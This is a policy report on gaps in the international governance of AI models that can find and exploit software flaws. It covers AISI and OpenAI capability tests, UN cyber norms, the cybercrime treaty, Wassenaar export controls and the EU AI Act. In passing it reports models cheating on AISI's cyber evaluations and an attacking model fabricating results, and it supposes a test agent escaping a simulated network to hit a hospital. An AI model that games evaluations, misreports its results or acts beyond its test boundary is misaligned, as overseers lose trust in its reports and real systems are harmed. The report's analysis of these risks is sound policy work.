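# International governance of dangerous AI cyber capabilities: the gaps, unequal access, and proposals for inclusive arrangements

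## What dangerous cyber capabilities are and what counts as a governance gap

International governance of AI cyber capabilities consists of the treaties, voluntary norms, export rules, company policies and agreements between states that bear on AI models able to break into computer systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that until 2025, people who misused language models mostly used them as assistants, for instance to write better phishing emails or produce malware faster. By the end of 2026, the best frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of these models, but the software the models can attack runs in every country. A government with no such company on its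 territory may have to defend its hospitals and power grid against a model that it has never tested and its security staff cannot use.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an exploit is code that makes use of it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a vulnerability in a mobile phone, found in tests that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Apps on the phone need one permission to read text messages and another to change them, but Astra found that an app with permission only to read messages could also alter or delete them. The phone's maker did not know of the flaw and had no fix for it, which made it a zero-day, named for the zero days the maker has had to repair it. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, and it protects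 only the people who install it.

Finding such a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. The software's maker cannot write a patch until somebody has found the vulnerability, and a working exploit is good proof that the problem is real. Attackers also want vulnerabilities and working exploits, as New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations in that country in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Defenders already use this capability. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the UK's NCSC, adds detecting intrusions and automating responses to them as defensive uses.

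An attacker who finds a software flaw can use it straight away, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (Just Security) puts the usual lag between a patch's release and its installation at weeks to months. For a long time the harm from this delay was limited, because experts needed a great deal of time to write exploits and attackers exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities. A model that can write an exploit within minutes or hours removes that protection.

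Some security weaknesses take years to fix. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by frontier AI companies threatened the encryption that protects sensitive information. According to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, the head of the NCSC wanted the most affected organisations to aim to finish moving to stronger encryption by January 2031.

### How testers measure the capability

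Testers begin with small exercises such as capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that each task tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines.

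For that reason AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which it can test attack skills. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

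A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts, luck may account for part of the rise. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April score on The Last Ones, so Anthropic's lead over at least one competitor had lasted only weeks.

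AISI estimates the pace of progress from a set of narrower exercises. It records how long a human expert would need for each one, then calculates the length of task at which a given model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than about 2.8 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

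AISI could not tell whether those two models began a faster trend or were a one-off jump, partly because its exercises had become too easy. Only six would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had also timed human experts on only about a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Figures from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, so the direction of the trend is hard to dispute, but the exact rate is less reliable.

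OpenAI uses a scale of its own. In August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level at which it had never placed a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

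- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened (that is, specially protected) critical systems in the real world, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when it has nothing but a broadly stated goal.

The evidence OpenAI cited included expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working exploits.

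Irregular's results are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This does not directly contradict OpenAI, because the two tested different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But the assessment then depends heavily on how that word is interpreted, and OpenAI's interpretation is the one that counts, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release.

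The newest result, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), was published on 1 December and concerns a range with much stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time it was used, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

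### What a simulation cannot show

None of these tests shows how a model would perform against a network that people are actively defending. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching. Its network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Some standard Windows protections were off, and an error in a router's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally lead the models to refuse such work. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a pass does not always mean that a model did the intended work.

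Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI limits how much computation a model may use on a task, and success rates were still rising at the limit. AISI described the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that frontier models change the risk calculation for every organisation. But in remarks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, a point that probably matters more than the others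 to a hospital or a town council.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and only a few months have passed since its launch.

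### Evidence from real attacks

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used the company's coding agent, an AI system that can write and run programs, for espionage against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of intrusions succeeded. The model's output included overstated findings and some made-up results, so the operators had to check it by hand. Woodward and Rogoyski call this the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale.

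The account comes only from Anthropic, which was investigating the misuse of its own product, and outsiders cannot independently check a figure like 80 to 90 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI developers, who compete for enormous sums of investment, benefit from announcements about how dangerous their models are. But a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably not have disclosed that the model made things up and that most of the targets resisted the attacks. The broad outline seems credible, though the percentage is best read as Anthropic's estimate.

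More recent reports are harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among the recent targets of AI-assisted attacks. In December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months, but in the remarks LBC quotes, he did not say how many involved AI.

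The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 points to older problems. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise conclude that AI has so far scaled up attacks on existing weaknesses but has not let attackers into well-maintained systems. The Zero Energy result, which came after both, is a reason to doubt that this will last.

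### Where the capability sits

Few countries can build such a model. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as quoted by The Indian Express.

| | Notable AI models, 2025 | Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
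| United States | 59 | 75% |
| China | 35 | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 10% |

A cluster here is a large group of linked computers used for AI work. The percentages include only clusters covered by the panel's sources, and they show where the machines are located, which may differ from where their owners or users are. Neither column measures cyber capability directly. A model may also spread far beyond the country that produced it, especially if its developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters), as several Chinese companies do. Still, the imbalance is so large that better counting would be unlikely to reverse it.

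Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". This dependence matters more because the countries without models often have the weakest defences. The UN panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has limited means to withstand and repair the damage. Just Security makes a similar point about schools, hospitals and utilities that run old systems for which no patches exist, including those in rich countries.

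### Five questions for finding a gap

The UN panel counts dozens of instruments on ethics and human rights in AI, but finds them fragmented and seldom tested for their effect. Identifying a governance gap requires checking whether any of them addresses a particular danger. A gap exists where a risk crosses borders and the international arrangements around it fail to bind the relevant actor, cover the relevant conduct, act in time or include the states affected.

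Suppose criminals gain access to a model built in the United States and use it to shut down a Kenyan hospital's computers. Five questions help locate the governance gap.

1. Whom does the rule bind? A treaty places duties on governments, and it usually reaches a developer only once the developer's own government has passed a law. A company's promise binds the company at most. The criminals may live in a country that has accepted neither.
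2. What conduct does it cover? Training a model, testing it internally, releasing it, supplying it to foreigners and attacking a hospital with it are separate acts. A ban on hacking places no duty on a developer with careless safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski object that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release, although a serious failure at OpenAI in July 2026 occurred during an internal test.
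3. Does it act before or after harm? A duty to test the model, or to warn the makers of the hospital's software about a vulnerability, could prevent the attack. A prosecution starts when the hospital has already lost its records. The faster a model can turn a vulnerability into an exploit, the less an after-the-fact rule is worth to the victim.
4. Who takes part? Kenya might help to write the rule, or only receive warnings under it, or have access to the model for its own defence. It might also have none of these.
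5. What follows a breach? The answer may be a fine, the loss of a licence, public criticism or nothing at all. A rule with no consequence can still shape behaviour, but a state that relies on it is relying on goodwill.

Doing well on some of these questions can mean doing worse on others. An arrangement open to every state does well on participation, but it may take years to negotiate and end in duties too vague to bind anyone. A pact between the few states that host developers could move faster and reach the companies that matter most, but Kenya would be outside it and might still not learn of the vulnerability until the attack.

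## The UN cyber norms, the cybercrime convention and the Wassenaar export list

Before AI models could carry out attacks, states had negotiated three sets of rules relevant to hacking: a list of UN norms for governments, a UN treaty on cybercrime and an export control list. The negotiators had human attackers in mind. How far the rules apply to an AI developer, or to a model acting on its own, depends on their wording.

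### The UN norms of 2015

The UN uses the term ICT, for information and communications technology, where most people would say computers and networks. In 2015 a group of government experts proposed 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in using them, which the UN later confirmed, as CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* (2026) recounts. Three of them bear most directly on AI models that can hack:

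- **Territory.** States should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with ICTs.
- **Vulnerabilities.** States should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about the available remedies.
- **Malicious tools.** States should seek to prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools and techniques.

All three norms use the word "should". A government that ignores one breaks no treaty, and other governments can do little beyond criticising it. The norms also don't apply to companies. A state can meet the norm on vulnerabilities by setting up a reporting scheme, even if a developer whose model has found a thousand flaws never uses it.

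The norms are voluntary because governments could not agree on anything stronger, and still can't. According to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*, a Russian newspaper report on UN talks in July 2026, Russia and a number of other states want any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, insist on voluntary ones. The existing norms address states because they came out of UN talks on international security, where the worry was governments attacking one another.

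The territory norm resembles an older legal principle called due diligence. *Due diligence in cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes it as each state's duty not to tolerate activities on its soil that it knows are harming other states' rights. The International Court of Justice applied the principle in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in Albanian waters. A state is answerable for an attack launched from its soil only if it knew about the activity and did not do what it reasonably could to stop it.

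Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding law in cyberspace. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece, argues that it is, and that a UN expert group confirmed this in 2021. That reading is generous, because the group's report discussed due diligence under the voluntary norms and described what states are expected to do. During the 2025 negotiations on the next major UN text, some delegations complained that it did not adequately reflect due diligence, Digital Watch reported.

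The wording of the territory norm also creates a significant problem for addressing criminal misuse of AI. In international law, only states and international organisations commit "internationally wrongful acts". A ransomware gang's attack is a crime, but it is wrongful in this sense only if a state is responsible for it. Read literally, the norm therefore does not cover a gang that acts alone, although UNIDIR's broader definition would.

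### What the Global Mechanism has done on AI

States now discuss the norms in a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism on ICT security, which held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting on 20–24 July. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) explains that the mechanism inherited both the existing norms and the dispute about binding rules. The mechanism works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

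The Mechanism's predecessor, a working group open to all UN members, had already noted in its final report in July 2025 that AI had made malicious activity easier, for instance by generating malware. According to IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, the group also recognised a need to keep AI systems themselves secure. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to give emerging AI threats priority, while the United States and Israel opposed discussing them in depth, arguing that the subject was outside the mandate of both the working group and its successor. This objection is awkward for other countries because most of the companies concerned are American.

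States discussed AI anyway at the July 2026 session. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) lists France, Japan and Brazil among the states that called AI a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities and lets attackers with fewer resources do more. (UNIDIR prepared this summary with AI tools and had staff check it, but warns that it may contain errors.) Delegations also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate the work of other UN bodies on AI. The session's concrete results were procedural. States adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and the chair confirmed the diplomats who would lead two thematic groups.

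One of those groups, led by Australia and Egypt, covers emerging threats and the effect of new technology on critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals, so AI fits most naturally there. The other helps states build up their defences, and Thailand asked it to put AI among its first subjects, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The groups' first meetings were scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Because the groups are informal, participants can hear from technical experts and speak more freely than in the full meeting, but EU Cyber Direct points out that the groups have no authority to make decisions.

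States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part in the Mechanism. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the blocked organisations run networks or research cyberattacks. Excluding them is a particular problem for AI, because governments without a frontier developer or a testing institute have few other ways to learn what the models can do.

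AI is on the Mechanism's agenda, but the Mechanism has so far produced no new commitment on it. Because the Mechanism is permanent, states can return to the subject each year. It is doubtful that they will do so fast enough, because the Mechanism reviews its working methods only every five years, while AI models' cyber skills improve markedly within months.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

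The UN Convention against Cybercrime, or Hanoi Convention, is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it once it enters into force. It reaches individuals indirectly, by requiring those states to criminalize acts such as entering a computer system without permission, damaging data, disrupting a system, and making or supplying tools for these purposes. VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention* notes that the treaty also covers online child abuse and money laundering.

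All the hacking offences require intent, but the intent required varies. Article 7, on illegal access, covers anyone who deliberately enters a system without the right to do so, though a state may require more. Azerbaijan's reservation, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, limits the offence to people who get past security measures with the intent to obtain data or some other dishonest or criminal intent.

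That option matters to researchers who look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them. In a state that keeps the basic version, a researcher who tests a hospital's system without permission may be committing a crime, even if she only wants to warn the hospital. Article 11, on tools, has a safeguard for authorised testing, but a lot of useful research is done without authorisation.

Article 11 is also the provision that comes closest to covering AI developers. It applies to anyone who makes or distributes a program designed or adapted primarily for committing the hacking offences, if they intend it to be used that way. This clearly covers a criminal who builds a password-stealing program and sells it to other criminals. The article is hard to apply to a company that releases a general-purpose model, because the model was built for many uses and the company does not intend its customers to commit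 crimes with it. Carelessness about safeguards does not amount to intent. Article 18 requires states to make companies liable, but only for taking part in the treaty's offences, and it lets each state choose between criminal, civil and administrative penalties.

The duties to cooperate apply mostly after a crime. Member states must handle extradition requests, help each other obtain evidence, and be able to order electronic data to be preserved quickly. Cooperation on evidence extends beyond hacking to any serious crime, which the treaty defines as one punishable by at least four years in prison. In an AI case, the most useful evidence might be the developer's record of what a suspect asked the model to do.

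#### Ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and by early December 2026 only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. Many more states have signed. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 did so when it opened for signature in October 2025. The official count in UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* was 79 by July 2026, and *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) gives a total of 96 by 4 December. India, Indonesia and the Netherlands were among those that signed in September. China and Russia have also signed, but the United States has not.

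Some forecasts were much too optimistic. In VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* (2026), the Australian political scientist Carl Thayer thought the 40 ratifications could come before the treaty closes for signature on 31 December 2026. With four weeks left, 37 were still needed. Propp attributes the delay to slow national procedures, so the treaty may simply need more time.

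In the meantime, many states can use the Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention, which has similar hacking offences. It had 82 parties in June 2026, including the United States but not China or Russia, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). If the Hanoi Convention enters into force with China as a party, other states could request Chinese developers' records under a cybercrime treaty for the first time.

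#### The human rights dispute

Russia first pushed for the convention, and early drafts alarmed civil society groups and large technology companies. The final text is narrower, but the main objection remains. According to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the treaty lets individual countries, including those with a record of abuses, decide how to protect human rights. A government could ask another for a dissident's messages on the pretext of a serious crime, and the requesting country's own law would set most of the limits on how it used them.

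Supporters reply that the convention expressly protects rights. *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*, an article in the state-run Việt Nam News, stresses the convention's balance between security, privacy and sovereignty. Article 6 does rule out reading the convention as permission to suppress freedom of expression, and a state may refuse a request for help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions.

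These protections work best when the state receiving the request wants to use them. A government that cares about the dissident can refuse to hand over the messages, but if both governments want him in prison, the treaty gives outsiders little power to stop them from cooperating. They could cooperate without any treaty, so the convention adds danger mainly by giving their cooperation respectability and routine channels. The GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime, considers the convention a real opportunity for many of the states that signed, because it gives them a platform for international cooperation that they might otherwise lack.

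A UN meeting in January 2027 is due to consider whether to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that could extend the treaty. Propp sees this as another opening for Russia's attempts to control information. A protocol could in principle cover AI, but governments worried about the existing text have reason to be wary of reopening it.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement applies when goods are exported, which is earlier than a criminal trial. Its members agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses) and commit to controlling their export. Each government then writes the list into its own law and decides whom to license, which is why The Cipher Brief calls the arrangement a voluntary agreement.

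The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 members when the dispute described below began, and India became the 42nd in December 2017. The United States, Russia, Japan, the United Kingdom and most EU countries belong. China does not, so the list does not directly apply to half of the producer states. Russia's membership makes the list hard to change, because members decide by consensus.

#### The control on intrusion software

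In 2013 Wassenaar members added controls relating to "intrusion software". The definition covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make the computer run outside instructions. Many exploits fit this definition. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the list controls products specially designed or modified to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

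Negotiators took this roundabout approach because companies were selling governments complete surveillance systems for breaking into the phones of journalists and opponents. The negotiators told Just Security that they wanted to curb that trade without restricting the exploits that security researchers exchange.

Researchers worried that, under this wording, explaining how an exploit works could be treated as exporting the technology to develop intrusion software, and that a company might need a licence to warn a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to adopt the controls in 2015, it received almost 300 comments that raised substantial concerns (BIS, 2022). *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) places the episode in a longer history of attempts to control security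 technology and treats ambiguity as one of its central problems.

The United States went back to the other members and asked for changes, which they published in December 2017. A US government notice on GovInfo describes three:

1. The text now refers to "command and control", to aim it more precisely at tools with malicious uses.
2. The control on technology no longer applies when people exchange it for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
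3. Certain products, in essence those limited to installing authorised updates, fall outside the control on software.

The final US rule followed in May 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. A frontier model can be released and become obsolete in much less time.

#### Whether a model falls under the list

The control on products that generate intrusion software seems to describe Mythos Preview but may not cover it, because the control applies only to products "specially designed or modified" for that purpose. A general-purpose model can generate exploits, but it can also write poems and tax software, and its developer would argue that it is not specially designed for any of these tasks. The control is much more likely to cover a version trained further to break into systems. It is unclear how much extra training would be enough, and each member's licensing authority would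 have to decide.

Published weights can also escape export controls, because the Wassenaar list generally exempts software in the public domain, meaning software made available without restrictions on its further distribution. On that reading, a company could need a licence to sell an attack model to one foreign customer but not to publish its weights for everyone. The result is odd but deliberate, since the exemption protects ordinary open-source software and published research.

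The Wassenaar list fits poorly with access over the internet, because it controls transfers of goods, software and technology. A customer who uses a model on the developer's servers receives answers, while the weights stay on those servers. An answer might contain controlled technology, but an exploit in the answer is intrusion software, which the list does not control. National governments can go further than Wassenaar, as the United States did with its export directive of June 2026.

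### An attack that involves three states

Suppose a developer in state A releases a model, a criminal in state B uses it to write an exploit, and an attack using that exploit shuts down a hospital in state C. Suppose also that conditions favor the existing rules: the cybercrime convention is in force, all three states have joined it and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and all three take the UN norms seriously.

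| Moment | UN norms | Cybercrime convention | Wassenaar list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model | A should seek to prevent malicious tools from spreading | No offence unless the developer intends a crime | Licence only if the model is specially designed for intrusion |
| Tests reveal a flaw in the hospital's software | A should encourage the developer to report it | No duty to report | No licence needed to report it abroad |
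| Criminal writes the exploit | B should act if it knows | B must treat this as a crime | Exploit itself is not controlled |
| Criminal attacks the hospital | B should act if it knows | B and C must treat this as a crime | No duty |
| C asks for help | A and B should assist | A and B must help with evidence; B must deal with an extradition request | No duty |

If anyone invokes the norm on malicious tools when the model is released, A's government can reasonably reply that the model is a general product with safeguards and that it helps defenders. None of the three instruments places a binding duty on the developer to test the model before release or to tell C that it exists.

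Fixing the flaw in the hospital's software is the best way to prevent the attack. If the developer finds the flaw during testing and reports it to the software's maker, the hospital may get a patch in time. The Wassenaar exemption removes an obstacle to reporting the flaw, and the UN norm encourages it, but nothing requires the developer to look for the flaw or report it.

The first binding rule to apply is B's criminal law, when the criminal writes the exploit. At this point, probably only the criminal knows about it. The developer might notice the suspicious requests, but the treaty does not require it to monitor its users or alert B's police. If the criminal runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer cannot see the requests.

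State A's duties to cooperate begin only after the attack. C can ask A to preserve the developer's records and can obtain them through A's courts. These records may identify the account behind the attack. B must consider C's request to extradite the suspect. If B refuses only because he is its citizen, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors. If the attacker used downloaded weights, there may be no records in A, and the case then depends on what B's police can find.

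Due diligence could in theory require A to act earlier. If the criminal is running the attack through a model hosted in A, then A's territory is being used, and A would have to act once it knew. But the company has that knowledge, and none of the three instruments requires it to tell the government. B's position is similar. A government that wants to avoid the duty has a reason not to investigate closely, although many lawyers would argue that it cannot rely on deliberate ignorance.

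The convention would probably help C less if there were no criminal and the developer's own AI agent broke into the hospital during a test that was supposed to stay inside a simulated network. The hospital would suffer the same damage, but no person would have meant to enter its systems. The convention's hacking offences would therefore probably not apply, and C would lose much of its basis for requesting evidence. Whether C learned what happened would depend on the developer and on A's domestic law.

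### Whether existing law is enough

The European Union called international law "fit for purpose in this digital age" in EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered at the Global Mechanism in July. More than 100 states have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, individually or through regional bodies such as the African Union. The EU includes due diligence among the applicable rules. It wants states to develop a common understanding of the law, work through realistic scenarios and help countries that lack the expertise to do the same.

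*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* extends the argument to AI, which it says does not necessarily require new mandates or renegotiated norms, because rules about behaviour and intent do not depend on the tool used. A state that attacks a hospital breaks the same rules whether a soldier or a model writes the exploit. New negotiations could also take years and end with less than states have already accepted, because decisions require consensus and states have long been split over binding obligations.

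CircleID's opinion piece on the Mechanism makes the most concrete proposal, which is for the first thematic group to write guidance on how much a state must know before its due diligence duty begins and what it must then do. Its example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims worldwide since 2020. Their locations are known, and local authorities have tolerated or even protected some of them. The piece attributes the failure to act to politics, which would also hinder a new treaty.

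This argument is strong for the criminal in B. Once B joins the convention, it must make his conduct a crime, and a clearer account of due diligence would make it harder for B to ignore him. The argument is weaker for the developer in A, because the old rules cover new tools by focusing on behaviour and intent, which leaves out a company that releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards but intends no harm. States could extend the norms on vulnerabilities and malicious tools to cover some of this without a new treaty, by agreeing that a responsible government requires its developers to test models and report the flaws they find. Each government would still need a domestic law to make its companies comply.

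## The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and companies' own commitments

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties directly on companies that supply AI models in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. A Council of Europe treaty and a series of company promises also deal with AI, but they have much weaker enforcement.

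### Which models face the strictest duties

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Suppliers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. The duties relevant to hacking apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a model's unusual capabilities cause large-scale damage in the EU.

A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, according to the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

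Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It can contest the presumption, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the company must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk.

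Training computation is only a rough guide to a model's hacking ability. The largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic very probably exceed the threshold, but a smaller model trained heavily on exploits might not, in which case the Commission would have to notice and designate it. A model that could only break into computers might not count as general-purpose. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk, so developers cannot avoid the rules for such models by publishing the weights.

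### What the company has to do

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from developing the model.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
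4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta refused.

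Every signatory to this chapter must examine four risks: cyber offence, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The Code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by making them possible for less skilled people or by increasing the damage that skilled attackers can do. Its examples include finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits automatically.

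In outline, the company behind a model like Astra would develop scenarios of how somebody might use the model in an attack, test how much the model would help, and compare the result with risk levels defined in advance. It would normally also have to bring in independent outside evaluators. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, before going further. It would send the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning.

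The company must also protect the weights from theft. Under the Code, it must guard against at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and it judges which other attackers to expect. That judgement matters a lot for a model with dangerous cyber skills, because foreign intelligence services would be among the most likely thieves.

The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

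| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's weak point is that each company defines its own risk levels. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions while both follow the Code. The AI Office can challenge their reasoning, but it has no official threshold above which a model's hacking ability is unacceptable.

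### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

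The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on when evaluating it. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would show what its testers are doing. In urgent cases, it can order temporary measures before opening proceedings if there is apparent evidence of a breach. One stated purpose of these measures is to keep a model off the market.

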